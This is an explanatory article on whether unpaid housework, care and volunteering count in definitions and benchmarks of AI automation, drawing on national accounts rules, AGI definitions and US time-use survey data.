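# Unpaid household and care work in measures of AI automation

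## What is unpaid work, and why does it matter for "most work"?

Unpaid work is housework, care and volunteering that people do without pay but could in principle pay someone else to do. Examples include cooking the family dinner, bathing a toddler, driving an elderly parent to hospital and serving meals at a food bank. Economists have disagreed for about a century over whether national income should include it. The question now also matters for artificial intelligence (AI), because companies and researchers often describe their goal as a machine that can do some large share of human work, and calculating that share requires deciding what counts as work.

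The best-known goal of this kind comes from OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. Its Charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The wording dates from April 2018, according to *AGI*, a briefing from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, restated the company's mission in *Our principles* (2026) but did not redefine AGI, so the 2018 definition still stands.

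### The fraction behind "most"

"Most" describes a fraction. Above the line is the work that AI can do to a stated standard, and below it is all the work there is:

coverage = work that AI can do ÷ all work

The bottom number is the denominator, and the result is AI's coverage. The Charter doesn't include a list of tasks, a cut-off or a unit, though "most" presumably means more than half. The two obvious units, hours and money, can give opposite answers. Suppose a tiny economy consists of six hours of cleaning at £10 an hour and four hours of legal work at £60 an hour. An AI system that does all the legal work and none of the cleaning covers 40 per cent of the hours. It also covers £240 of the £300 total, or 80 per cent, so it does most of the work only if work is measured in money.

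Unpaid work widens the gap between measuring work in hours and measuring it in money. In time-use surveys, it takes up roughly as many hours as paid work, so including it roughly doubles the total hours against which automation is measured. A measure in money counts it as zero unless someone assigns it a monetary value. Both measures require first deciding which activities count as work.

### What GDP counts

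Governments already use a line of this sort. Gross domestic product (GDP) is the total value that a country's producers add in a year. Statisticians compile it under an internationally agreed rulebook, the System of National Accounts (SNA), which sets a production boundary between activities that count towards GDP and activities that don't.

Some unpaid work falls inside the boundary. A consultation draft of the latest edition's opening chapter, the United Nations' *Introduction*, includes everything that people produce for sale, the services that governments and charities provide free, and all the goods that households make for themselves. These goods include the vegetables a family grows and eats, the firewood it gathers and the water it carries home. The draft excludes most services that members of a household provide for one another, such as cooking, cleaning, repairs and childcare. The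 only household services it includes are the work of paid domestic staff and the housing that owner-occupiers provide for themselves. Looking after a child therefore adds to GDP when a paid nanny does it, but not when the child's father does.

The British economist Pigou gave the classic illustration of how odd this can get in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920). He considered a definition of national income that included only what people sell for money, and listed the paradoxes that followed. If a man marries his housekeeper, national income falls. Say he had been paying her £20,000 a year. After the wedding she does the same cooking and cleaning without a wage, so national income is £20,000 lower. On the same definition, a farmer would reduce national income by eating his own meat and vegetables instead of selling them and buying food, and Sunday school teachers could raise it by paying one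 another salaries. Today's rules count home-grown food but still leave out the wife's unpaid cooking and cleaning.

An AI measure that includes only the work counted in GDP has the same problem. A robot that took over the housekeeper's cooking before the wedding would add to AI's coverage, but one that took over the same cooking afterward would not.

The SNA calls unpaid household services "productive in an economic sense" but leaves them out of GDP because of how GDP is used. The income from a home-cooked meal is used up in eating it, so it is of little use for studying inflation or a slump, and large estimated sums could hide what is happening in markets. Goods are closer to the market than services because a family can still decide to sell its potatoes after digging them up, whereas it decides to eat its own cooking before it starts to cook. Labour statistics also use the production boundary.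 If that boundary included housework, everyone who does housework for their own family would count as self-employed, and unemployment would be, in the United Nations draft's words, "virtually impossible by definition".

These are decent reasons for keeping GDP as it is. They seem weaker for a measure of AI, where counting unpaid work would not distort an unemployment rate. Pigou took a similarly practical view. He thought that any definition narrower than the whole flow of goods and services would produce some paradoxes, but that a definition that wide could not be measured in money. He settled on a narrow standard definition that left out what people do free for their families, and reserved the right to use a wider one when a problem required it.

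The official statistical definition of work already covers more than GDP counts. In 2013 an international conference of labour statisticians defined work as any activity to produce goods or provide services, for other people or for one's own use. The definition's five forms of work include employment (work for pay or profit), volunteering, and production for one's own household.

### The third-person criterion

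A wider definition of work still needs a limit, because one that included everything people value would include sleep and be useless. Under the usual test, which the economist Margaret Reid proposed in *Economics of Household Production* in 1934, an activity is work if the household could delegate it to someone outside. This is called the third-person criterion ("third-party" in United Nations documents). The BEA, the US agency that calculates GDP, asks whether someone would pay another person to do the activity. Childcare passes this test because many parents pay for it, while watching television fails because nobody pays someone else to do it for them.

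Cooking counts as work because a hired cook or a restaurant can produce the meal. Sleep and exercise don't count, because nobody can get rested or fit by hiring someone else to sleep or exercise for them. A trainer can coach a client, but the client still has to do the exercise. Study doesn't count either, and the United Nations draft excludes learning from production because nobody can do it on the student's behalf. Teaching can be done by someone else, so when a mother spends half an hour explaining fractions to her son, only her time counts as work.

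The same distinction applies to a haircut. Cutting hair is a service to another person, but sitting in the chair is not, because nobody can have a haircut for someone else.

The table compares the two tests. They give different results for only a few kinds of activity, but those activities take up a large part of most people's day.

| Activity | Could someone outside the household do it? | In GDP? |
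|---|---|---|
| A nanny minds a child for wages | Yes | Yes |
| A parent minds the same child | Yes | No |
| A family grows vegetables for its own table | Yes | Yes |
| The family cooks them | Yes | No |
| A household carries its water home | Yes | Yes |
| A volunteer cleans a church | Yes | No |
| A student revises for an exam | No | No |
| Someone sleeps, or goes for a run | No | No |

Because the criterion depends on what another person could do, an activity does not enter or leave the denominator when a machine learns to do it, which suits a measure of AI.

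It is less clear when applied to playing with one's child. Parents pay babysitters to play with children, so play counts as work under the BEA's wording. A 2017 United Nations guide has a stricter version, which requires that a hired person be able to provide the service without changing its usefulness to the household. The United Nations' draft chapter *Measuring well-being* repeats this requirement. A four-year-old who wants to play with her father may not see a babysitter as an equivalent. Play is in this sense a relational task, one whose result depends on the bond between the people involved. Official lists still count childcare as unpaid work, though a strict reading of the 2017 wording could exclude some of those hours.

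Cutting one's own hair is also hard to classify. The 2017 definition includes personal care among the things people can only do for themselves, but a man who trims his own hair could have paid someone to do it. Taken literally, the criterion also counts pregnancy as work, since surrogate mothers carry children for pay.

Travel is a more ordinary case and probably involves more hours. The United Nations draft counts the time people spend driving themselves, even to work or a night out, because they could have paid for transport instead, but it does not count walking. The BEA's description of household production includes travel for household tasks, which would cover a trip to the supermarket but not the commute. For someone who drives to an office every day, the choice between these definitions could change their unpaid work by several hours a week.

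Enjoyment also makes it harder to separate unpaid work from leisure. Planning a holiday feels like leisure to some people and administration to others, and the United Nations draft counts it as work only if someone else could have done the planning with the same outcome. Gardening and looking after a pet count whether or not the person enjoys them. This seems right, if only because paid hours count as work even when people enjoy their jobs.

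A parent who answers office emails while minding a toddler is doing two kinds of work under the criterion, but it gives no way to divide the time between them. Zwijnenburg and Payne (2024) listed new guidance on simultaneous activities among the planned features of the 2025 edition of the SNA.

### Housework, care and volunteering

Unpaid work that passes the test falls into three broad groups, and they would make quite different demands on a machine.

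Housework means maintaining the home and providing what the household uses. It includes cooking, cleaning, laundry, repairs, shopping and paying bills. The result usually doesn't depend much on who does the work. For example, a clean shirt is much the same whoever washed it.

Care is work on or with another person. Childcare includes feeding, dressing, helping with homework and supervision, which may involve little more than being present. Care for adults can include changing a bandage, helping someone out of bed or giving emotional support. The line between care and housework is partly a matter of convention. For example, the United Nations draft classifies cooking a child's dinner under food and feeding it to the child under childcare.

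Volunteering is unpaid, non-compulsory work for people outside one's own household or family. A volunteer may work through an organisation, such as a food bank, or directly, as when someone mows a neighbour's lawn. GDP values a charity's output at what the charity spent to produce it, so volunteers' unpaid time adds nothing. Work that produces goods is again the exception. In the European Union, GDP includes the work of volunteers who build a church but not of those who later clean it.

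### The 2025 System of National Accounts

National accountants have known from the start that their figures leave out unpaid household work. The National Academies' *Beyond the Market* (2005) recounts that a landmark American study of 1923 valued the services of the country's housewives in 1909 at the average earnings of paid domestic workers, which came to 30.7 per cent of the market total. Official GDP excluded these services, and the latest revision of the rules still does.

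That revision, the United Nations' *System of National Accounts 2025*, is the sixth version of the SNA. It keeps the basic framework of the 2008 edition but takes more account of well-being and sustainability. Unpaid household services remain outside GDP. The draft chapter on well-being describes their absence as a significant limitation when people use GDP to measure well-being, and explains how countries can record them in supplementary accounts, in money and in hours. The 2008 edition raised the problem but, as a United Nations guidance note pointed out, recommended no method for measuring or valuing the work. The new edition encourages countries to compile these accounts but does not require them to. The United States has kept one for nearly 30 years, according to BEA's *Expanded Indicators in U.S. Household Production Statistics*, without adding any of it to GDP.

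*Time-use and economic activity* (2025), a discussion paper on the SNA, lists the exclusion of household production among the problems that the revision left unresolved. It links this exclusion to technology, which often moves tasks out of the money economy and into the home. Washing machines moved work from commercial laundries to households, and online booking moved it from travel agents to their customers. An AI system that helps people fill in their own tax returns could move work from accountants to their clients in the same way. The accountants' hours would drop out of the paid total, and the hours their former clients spent on their returns would not count toward GDP.

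## Which AI milestones count unpaid work?

None of the best-known definitions and tests of advanced AI mentions unpaid work in its criteria. Most exclude it in effect, usually because their tasks come from lists of paid jobs. A few use phrases such as "every task", which may or may not include unpaid work such as cooking the family dinner.

A measure can leave out unpaid work even when it includes the tasks involved. A list of tasks may include bathing an elderly person because paid care aides do it, but the hours that sons and daughters spend on the same task are not counted. This omission matters when a milestone requires AI to do only most of the work, measured in hours, because AI could reach it without being able to bathe people if few hours of bathing are recorded. It doesn't matter when the milestone requires AI to do every task on the list, however many hours each takes.

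### "Every task" and "all occupations"

Surveys of AI researchers come closest to including unpaid work. In autumn 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which reports the third survey in a series that began in 2016. They asked 1,714 of the researchers when AI would reach "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They asked 774 about "full automation of labor", when machines could do the same for every occupation.

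The question leaves the status of unpaid work undefined. Taken literally, "every task" includes it. A father who changes nappies is doing a task, and he is also a worker under the labour statisticians' definition of work. But the machine has to be cheaper than he is, and he charges nothing, so the comparison requires a price for his time. Grace and colleagues also told respondents to ignore "aspects of tasks for which being a human is intrinsically advantageous", such as being accepted as a jury member. That exception could cover a child's wish to play with her father, which would exclude part of the relational side of childcare.

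An occupation normally means a paid job, so the occupations question leaves out unpaid work. But machines that could replace every paid worker could probably also do nearly every kind of unpaid work. Cooking, cleaning and childminding are all paid occupations too, and an activity counts as unpaid work under the third-person criterion only if someone outside the household could do it.

The forecasts suggest that few respondents had housework in mind. If "every task" means everything paid workers do plus everything families do for themselves, machines can't do every task before they can do all occupations. Yet the combined forecast gave machines an even chance of doing every task by 2047 and all occupations only by 2116. The 2016 survey produced the same order. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) put an even chance of machines doing every task 45 years away, in 2061, and an even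 chance of full automation of labour 122 years away.

Grace and colleagues don't know what explains the gap. The occupations question came after questions about four particular jobs, including surgeon and truck driver, and thinking through these may have made respondents more cautious. They also suggest, based on their experience testing the questions, that people were "thinking of automating occupations but not tasks as including physical manipulation". If so, the 2047 forecast leaves out most housework and hands-on care, regardless of its wording. Respondents also seem to have thought mainly of professional jobs. When asked for an occupation likely to be among the last to become automatable, they most often named computer and mathematical jobs, followed by scientific ones.

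The survey did include one household chore, folding laundry, among 39 separate tasks for which respondents estimated when AI could do them. It was included as a test of robotics and had no bearing on what share of work AI could do.

*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey that used a narrower definition, under which machines must outperform "the median human paid to do that task" on more than 90 per cent of "economically relevant" tasks. A robot that cooks dinner would therefore have to outperform a typical paid cook. It is unclear whether cooking that nobody pays for is "economically relevant". The threshold also counts tasks rather than hours or money, so cooking is one task whether a country spends a million hours a year on it or a billion, and the result depends on how finely the list of tasks is divided.

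### Why the source of the tasks decides the matter

Researchers who build scored benchmarks often take their tasks from O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database of occupations and the tasks each involves. O\*NET covers a lot of work that people also do unpaid at home, such as the tasks of personal care aides. But it lists every task under an occupation, and being a parent isn't an occupation. Researchers who start from O\*NET therefore omit unpaid work without having to justify the omission.

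*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, starts with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 per cent of US GDP. Within each sector, it selects the mainly digital occupations with the highest total wages. The benchmark covers 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, which together earn $3 trillion a year.

The method classifies occupations as digital by having an AI model label each O\*NET task as digital or not, then weighting the tasks using O\*NET's ratings. A task's weight is the average of its frequency (out of 7), importance (out of 5) and relevance (out of 100), each as a fraction of the maximum. A task with ratings of 3.5, 4 and 80 gets (0.5 + 0.8 + 0.8) ÷ 3 = 0.7. If an occupation has three tasks with weights of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.7, and only the first two are digital, its digital share is 1.3 ÷ 2.0, or 65 per cent, which meets the 60 per cent cut-off.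 When O\*NET lacks one of a task's ratings, the method uses the average for other tasks in the same occupation, but it has no similar way to account for work that belongs to no occupation, such as unpaid household and care work.

Unpaid work is excluded before the step that checks whether work is digital. A couple who do their household accounts on a laptop are doing digital work, but unpaid household services add nothing to any sector's GDP, and the couple earn no wages for the work. The later steps also rely on paid jobs. Task writers needed at least four years' professional experience in the occupation, and Patwardhan and colleagues valued each task by multiplying the time it took by the occupation's median hourly wage.

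Even the check for breadth uses O\*NET. The 220 public tasks cover 26 of O\*NET's 41 general work activities and 208 of the 1,470 specific tasks counted in the check. Such a check can't reveal that an activity is missing if O\*NET doesn't list it.

The paper lists several limitations, including that GDPval excludes manual and physical tasks and tasks that require communication between people. It doesn't list the absence of unpaid work. In October 2025 the best model tested, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat professionals on 47.6 per cent of the public tasks. Because the tasks are a sample of paid computer work, even a score of 100 per cent would not show how much of all work AI can do.

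A benchmark that doesn't rely on O\*NET can still leave out unpaid work. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) found O\*NET a poor fit for freelance work, so *Remote Labor Index* uses the job categories of Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers. The benchmark consists of 240 projects, representing more than 6,000 hours of work worth over $140,000. Most came from freelancers who sold the researchers samples of past work. Each project has a written brief, any files needed, a finished product, and a record of its cost and the hours it took, whereas unpaid household work rarely has a brief or a price.

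The index also excludes physical labour and projects that require interacting with other people. Those exclusions would rule out most care even if a family paid for it.

Unpaid work could have entered the index in one way. Mazeika and colleagues found 33 of their projects by looking for good digital work online, then asked its creators how long it had taken and what their labour was worth. This procedure does not require a client to have paid for the work. Any unpaid projects included this way would still be digital products, not cooking or care.

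### Time horizons

METR's time horizon, probably the most widely followed measure of AI progress, measures the length of tasks AI can complete rather than the share of all work it can do. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues assembled 170 tasks in software and machine-learning research. The easiest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds, and the hardest take many hours. They timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks and had AI models attempt them. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, at which the model succeeds half the time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), which analyses a later set of 228 software engineering tasks, puts GPT-4's time horizon at four minutes.

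The time horizon, given in minutes or hours, measures the length of tasks AI can complete, not the share of the world's work it can do. If the horizon doubles, that share might rise by a lot or hardly at all. The measure excludes housework and care simply because its tasks are about software.

Volunteer work is a partial exception. To check their results, Kwa and colleagues repeated the analysis on problems from large open-source projects such as Matplotlib and Django, to which many programmers contribute without pay. Their evidence includes some unpaid work because open-source code is public and easy to use in tests.

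A time horizon measured on software tasks can't stand in for one measured on household tasks. Kwa and colleagues found evidence that horizons differ by a large factor between types of task. Models also did worse on "messier" tasks, such as those where the surroundings change during the work, as they usually do in a kitchen with a toddler.

Anyone who extended the method to housework would also have to decide whose time to measure. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as regular maintainers to fix problems in METR's own code. A hired cook may similarly be slower in an unfamiliar kitchen than the person who lives there, so the same dinner could count as a short or long task depending on who was timed.

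### Definitions based on mental abilities

Another group of definitions covers cognitive tasks, whether paid or unpaid. These definitions exclude physical work, and therefore most housework.

Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI rank AI systems by how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they handle. A "Competent AGI" must do at least as well as the median skilled adult on "most cognitive tasks". Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) proposed the levels in *Position* and argued that tests should use tasks people value, treating value "not only as economic value but also social value, artistic value". Planning a week's meals or helping with homework could therefore count, but cooking the meals could not because the levels cover only non-physical tasks.

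Morris and colleagues considered five tests of AGI proposed by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, including a household skill, to "work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen". They noted that this test would require a robot and decided that physical ability should not be a condition for AGI. They also inferred that OpenAI didn't mean its Charter to cover robotics, since the company closed its robotics division in 2021. This is thin evidence about a text from 2018, and the Charter's phrase "economically valuable work" on its face includes physical jobs.

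Google DeepMind's follow-up, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), is less closely tied to work. It proposes a taxonomy of the human cognitive abilities that an AGI should match, and so measures those abilities rather than jobs or chores.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) also defines AGI as AI that can "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well ...". The paper calls this "human-level AI, not economy-level AI". Its test weights ten abilities equally, including memory, reasoning and visual processing. Because the test leaves out motor skills and touch, an AI system earns no credit for being able to cook, although it can earn credit for knowing about cooking. One sample question asks whether making a sandwich takes longer than baking bread.

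They use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for a system that "performs almost all tasks more effectively and affordably" than people, including physical tasks. This could cover housework and care, but they add that such a system would make human labour "economically obsolete", which sounds like a statement about jobs. "Affordably" is also hard to apply to unpaid work, as "more cheaply" is in the surveys, because a parent's labour has no wage to compare with.

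METR's working definition falls between those based on work and those based on cognition. It describes AI that automates "the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert level". This excludes laundry, which is physical. It may or may not include booking a child's dentist appointment, which is non-physical but unpaid, depending on whether "work" covers unpaid tasks.

A household chore also appears in Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's argument against having an AGI threshold at all. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), they point out that AI systems could be a national security concern and still not qualify as AGI "because they cannot fold clothes or drive cars". They would have governments watch for specific dangerous capabilities, such as expert-level virology, instead of waiting for a general milestone. Whether a milestone counts unpaid work makes no difference for that purpose.

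### When the definition was in a contract

For several years, a lot of money depended on what "most economically valuable work" meant. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, their contract defined AGI in almost exactly the Charter's words. The contract became public as a court exhibit in Elon Musk's case against Altman, according to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed*. Under the partnership's AGI clause, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. Until October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide when that had happened (Fortune, 2025).

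Under this wording, billions of dollars could have depended on the denominator. Microsoft would have had a reason to argue that "work" includes housework and care, because a larger and more physical denominator would delay the point at which AI met the definition and so prolong Microsoft's rights. OpenAI would have had a reason to argue for a narrow reading. Fortune described the definition as covering most economically valuable "cognitive" tasks. That word appears in neither the Charter nor the contract's definition, and it would exclude cleaning and cooking along with many paid jobs.

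The companies later turned to a test that was easier to measure. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) cites a December 2024 report by The Information on a 2023 agreement, under which OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. This test does not count unpaid work separately. A robot that did a family's laundry would count toward AGI only through the profit OpenAI made from it, however many hours it saved. Hendrycks and colleagues object to profit as a test for a different reason: a narrow product like the iPhone can earn billions without being generally intelligent.

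In October 2025 the partners changed the terms again, and OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft's rights to models and products would last through 2032 even if AGI came first, but OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Six months later, OpenAI (2026) stated that the payments would instead run through 2030, subject to a cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison took this to mean that the AGI clause was dead. The clause ended without anyone having to rule on whether work includes what people do at home.

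The table sets out how each milestone treats unpaid work.

| Milestone | Operative words or unit | Unpaid work | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researcher surveys, tasks | "every task" | Undefined | Could include it, but the cost comparison needs a price for unpaid time |
| AI researcher surveys, occupations | Every occupation | Out | Occupations are paid jobs, though many involve the same tasks |
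| 2019 researcher survey | "economically relevant" tasks | Undefined | The standard of comparison is a paid worker |
| GDPval | Tasks from 44 occupations | Out | Selection by GDP, wages and O\*NET |
| Remote Labor Index | Freelance projects | Out, with possible minor exceptions | Most projects come from a paid marketplace |
| METR time horizon | Length of task at 50 per cent success | Out, apart from some open-source code | Software tasks only |
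| METR's working definition of AGI | "non-physical work" | Physical out, rest undefined | No definition of "work" |
| Levels of AGI | "most cognitive tasks" | Physical out, rest could be in | Value need not be economic |
| AGI as Hendrycks and colleagues define it | Ten mental abilities | Not applicable | Measures abilities, not work |
| Replacement AI | "almost all tasks" | Undefined | Includes physical tasks, but refers to economic obsolescence |
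| OpenAI Charter and 2019 contract | "most economically valuable work" | Undefined | No list of tasks and no unit |
| Reported OpenAI–Microsoft profit test | About $100 billion in profit | Out | Counts only what OpenAI earns |

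## How do unpaid hours compare with paid hours?

In 2025, Americans aged 15 and over averaged 3.44 hours of unpaid work and 3.32 hours of paid work a day. Unpaid work would make up 51 per cent of the hours in a measure of AI automation that counted both, but most of the best-known AI milestones exclude it.

Total unpaid and paid hours are nearly equal across the adult population. The gap is wider for working-age people, for men and women taken separately, and for the world. It also depends on how one counts travel and child supervision, which take more time than one might expect.

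### How a time diary works

The US figures come from the American Time Use Survey (ATUS), which the Census Bureau has run since 2003 for the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the federal agency for employment data. The survey relies on time diaries that list everything a person did over one day and how long each activity took.

The Census Bureau takes households that have just finished the government's monthly labour force survey, picks one person aged 15 or over at random from each, and assigns that person a day of the week. An interviewer phones the day after and asks what the person did, in order, from 4 a.m. on the assigned day to 4 a.m. on the next. The interviewer also asks how long each activity lasted and, except for private activities such as sleeping and washing, where the person was and who else was there.

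Coders then give each activity a six-digit code. Their rules, some of which appear in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026), affect how much time counts as care. Making breakfast for one's son counts as food preparation, not childcare. Helping a spouse cook dinner is also food preparation, because the whole household eats the meal, but filling in an insurance form for a spouse counts as helping an adult. Coders classify travel by its purpose, so driving a child to school is childcare and driving to the supermarket is shopping.

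When people report doing two things at once, the interviewer asks which was the main one, and the standard tables include only this primary activity. If they can't choose, the first activity they mentioned is treated as primary.

A single day's diary is a poor guide to how one person usually spends their time. For example, a nurse whose assigned day was her day off would report no paid work. Averaging thousands of diaries balances out such differences, but the averages include everyone who did none of the activity. The average of 3.32 hours of paid work combines the 41.5 per cent of people who did some on an average day, for about eight hours, with the majority who did none. Household activities were more common, with 81 per cent of people doing some, for about two and a half hours.

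The 2025 results are based on about 6,100 interviews. Half of the assigned days fall on weekends, so statisticians weight the diaries to make weekends count for two days in seven.

The 2025 survey also has no diaries for the 43 days from 30 September to 11 November, because interviewers made no calls during the federal government shutdown of 1 October to 12 November. Statisticians used the remaining diaries from that quarter to represent all of it. Those diaries cover Thanksgiving and the weeks before Christmas, and the quarter's averages for cooking and shopping were the highest of the year. The Bureau can't measure the effect of the gap, though it notes that time use has varied little by season in the past. The effect on this comparison is probably small, since averaging only the first three quarters gives 3.42 unpaid hours and 3.31 paid hours.

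### The 2025 totals

The table compares paid work with the total of the unpaid categories in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Time spent in detailed primary activities*. All figures are average hours per day for people aged 15 and over.

| Activity | Everyone | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household activities | 1.99 | 1.58 | 2.38 |
| Purchasing goods and services | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.77 |
| Caring for and helping household members | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.61 |
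| Caring for and helping people in other households | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Volunteering | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| **All unpaid work** | **3.44** | **2.80** | **4.04** |
| **Paid work and related activities** | **3.32** | **3.82** | **2.84** |
| All work | 6.76 | 6.62 | 6.88 |

Across the roughly 273 million Americans in this age group, these averages come to about 340 billion hours of unpaid work and 330 billion hours of paid work a year. The difference is too small to mean much, because it is only seven minutes per person a day, while the quarterly averages for unpaid work ranged from 3.22 to 3.53 hours a day.

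Household activities make up well over half of the unpaid total. People spent 43 minutes a day preparing food and clearing up after it, and 34 minutes on housework such as cleaning and laundry. They spent 18 minutes a day buying goods and almost as long, 16 minutes, travelling to and from shops and other services.

Care takes up less than a fifth of the unpaid hours, partly because the average includes people with nobody to care for. Adults living with a child under six spent 2.3 hours a day on childcare as their main activity. Those whose youngest child was between 6 and 17 spent 47 minutes.

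Volunteering averages seven minutes a day per person, which adds up to about 12 billion hours a year. On a given day about one person in 19 volunteers, for a little over two hours. The estimate is rougher than the others because only about 320 of the 2025 diaries would have included any volunteering. It also covers only work done through an organisation. Mowing a neighbour's lawn as a favour counts as helping a person in another household, which is one row higher in the table.

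Women's working days are only 16 minutes longer than men's when paid and unpaid work are counted together, but unpaid work takes up 59 per cent of women's working time and 42 per cent of men's. Women do nearly four times as much laundry as men (16 minutes a day against 4), while men do twice as much lawn and garden care. An automation measure that counts only paid hours therefore gives more weight to men's work than to women's.

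On weekdays, people averaged 4.26 hours of paid work and 3.35 hours of unpaid work. On weekends and holidays, paid work fell to 1.11 hours, while unpaid work rose slightly to 3.69 hours.

### What happens when the boundaries move

Some of the time in these official categories is hard to call work. The paid total includes 13 minutes a day of work-related travel, most of it presumably commuting, and two minutes of job search. Employers don't usually pay for either. The unpaid total includes about five minutes a day spent receiving medical and personal care services, which fails the third-person criterion because nobody else can receive the care for you. Without these items, unpaid work takes 3.35 hours a day and paid work 3.07.

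However, this adjustment excludes commuting from paid work while still counting 25 minutes a day of trips to shops, schools and relatives as unpaid work. Excluding travel from both makes paid hours slightly higher than unpaid hours.

The United Nations draft takes the opposite approach and counts all driving as unpaid work. Unpaid work would then rise to at most 4.0 hours. This upper limit assumes that people drove themselves on every trip they reported, including trips to work and to the cinema, but some people walked, took a bus or rode as passengers.

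Whether play counts as work makes little difference by comparison. Excluding all the time adults spent mainly playing with children in their household, or attending their events, would lower the daily average by about five minutes.

| Version of the comparison | Unpaid hours | Paid hours | Unpaid share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official categories | 3.44 | 3.32 | 51% |
| Without commuting, job search and personal services received | 3.35 | 3.07 | 52% |
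| As above, without any travel | 2.93 | 3.07 | 49% |
| All travel outside paid work counted as unpaid, commuting included | 4.01 | 3.10 | 56% |
| Ages 25 to 64 only, without volunteering | 3.5 | 4.5 | 44% |

Limiting the comparison to people of working age has a larger effect than most of these choices. The last row is a simple average of four ten-year age bands. People aged 25 to 64 do about an hour more paid than unpaid work a day, and unpaid hours don't exceed paid hours in any of the four bands.

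Retired people account for most of the difference. People aged 65 to 74 average 4.0 hours of unpaid work, about as much as people aged 35 to 44, but only 1.1 hours of paid work. People over 75 average 3.8 hours of unpaid work and 16 minutes of paid work. Teenagers do little paid or unpaid work.

Whether to count retired people depends on the question. It makes sense to leave them out when studying how a typical worker's day divides between job and home, but a measure of how much of all work AI can do should include them, because cooking dinner is work whether or not the cook is retired.

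Even at working age, people with young children can do more unpaid than paid work. Women living with a child under six average 5.9 hours of unpaid work and 3.1 hours of paid work a day. Men in the same position average 3.8 unpaid hours and 5.1 paid hours. Both groups average about nine hours of work a day, including weekends.

### Other countries

International figures are harder to compare because statistical offices use different age limits and count travel under different categories. Researchers can address this by recoding each country's diaries into common categories. *Gender differences in time use across age groups* does this for ten industrialised countries, including the United Kingdom and the United States, between 2005 and 2015. It separates travel from both housework and paid work, so its housework totals would be lower than the official US totals for the same diaries.

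National headline figures differ in the activities and ages they cover. Britain's Office for National Statistics estimated that in 2015 women did 26 hours of unpaid work a week and men did 16. That is 3.7 and 2.3 hours a day, not far below the American figures, but the British total includes driving to work. Japan's 2021 survey put housework, childcare, nursing care and shopping at 3 hours 24 minutes a day for women and 51 minutes for men. It covers everyone aged 10 and over, which lowers the averages.

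In India's 2024 survey, women aged 15 to 59 who did any unpaid domestic work on a given day averaged 305 minutes of it. This widely reported figure is not directly comparable with the American averages, which include people who did none. Only about a quarter of Indian women in this age group did any employment-related work on a given day, compared with three-quarters of men, so the balance between paid and unpaid work differs far more by sex than in the United States.

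The usual global reference is a 2018 estimate from the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour. It combined surveys from 64 countries and put unpaid care work, which in the ILO's usage includes housework, at 16.4 billion hours a day. Women did 4 hours 25 minutes of unpaid work in a total working day of 7 hours 28 minutes, and men did 1 hour 23 minutes out of 6 hours 44 minutes. Averaging the figures for women and men gives 2.9 unpaid hours and 4.2 paid hours, so unpaid hours are comparable to paid hours but fewer, at about 41 per cent of the total.

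*The global human day* (Fajzel et al., 2023) averages time use over everyone alive, including children, and finds that economic activity takes up only about 2.6 hours of the day. It groups activities by purpose, such as preparing food, so a restaurant cook and a father making dinner fall into the same category. This grouping doesn't give a neat total for unpaid work, but it suggests a way to build a denominator for measures of AI automation without first dividing paid from unpaid work.

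### Minding a child while doing something else

Diaries that record one activity at a time miss a lot of childcare. When a mother cooks while her toddler plays on the kitchen floor, her time appears in the standard tables only as cooking. To measure this secondary childcare, ATUS interviewers go back over the diary and ask when the person had a child under 13 in their care while doing other things.

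Adults living with a child under 13 reported 5.1 hours of it a day in 2025. Women averaged 5.7 hours and men 4.3. The overall average was 4.0 hours on weekdays and 7.6 on weekends and holidays.

Adding 5.1 hours to these adults' unpaid work would count some of their time twice. They spent 1.2 of those hours on household activities, 0.3 on shopping and 0.3 on paid work, all of which the comparison already includes. Most of the remainder was leisure (1.9 hours), eating (0.7) and personal care (0.2). That time doesn't count as work in the standard tables, even if the person couldn't have left the house.

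*Unseen Efforts* (Ahmed and Hegewisch, 2026) used the 2024 survey to estimate how much secondary care people aged 15 and over provided, including care of older people as well as children. Women averaged 0.8 hours of direct care and 1.7 hours of secondary care a day, and men averaged 0.5 and 1.1. Secondary care therefore made up about two-thirds of the total.

The choice of measure can triple the total. The National Partnership for Women & Families (2025), an American advocacy group, used the same year's survey to calculate that Americans spend an average of 248 hours a year caring for others, which is close to what the direct care categories alone would give. The estimates in *Unseen Efforts* imply about 750 hours.

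There are three common ways to treat secondary care, and none is obviously correct. The simplest is to ignore it, as the standard tables do. This avoids double counting, so each day adds up to 24 hours. But it also implies that a father who watches television while responsible for two small children is doing no work, although a babysitter doing the same would be paid for all of that time.

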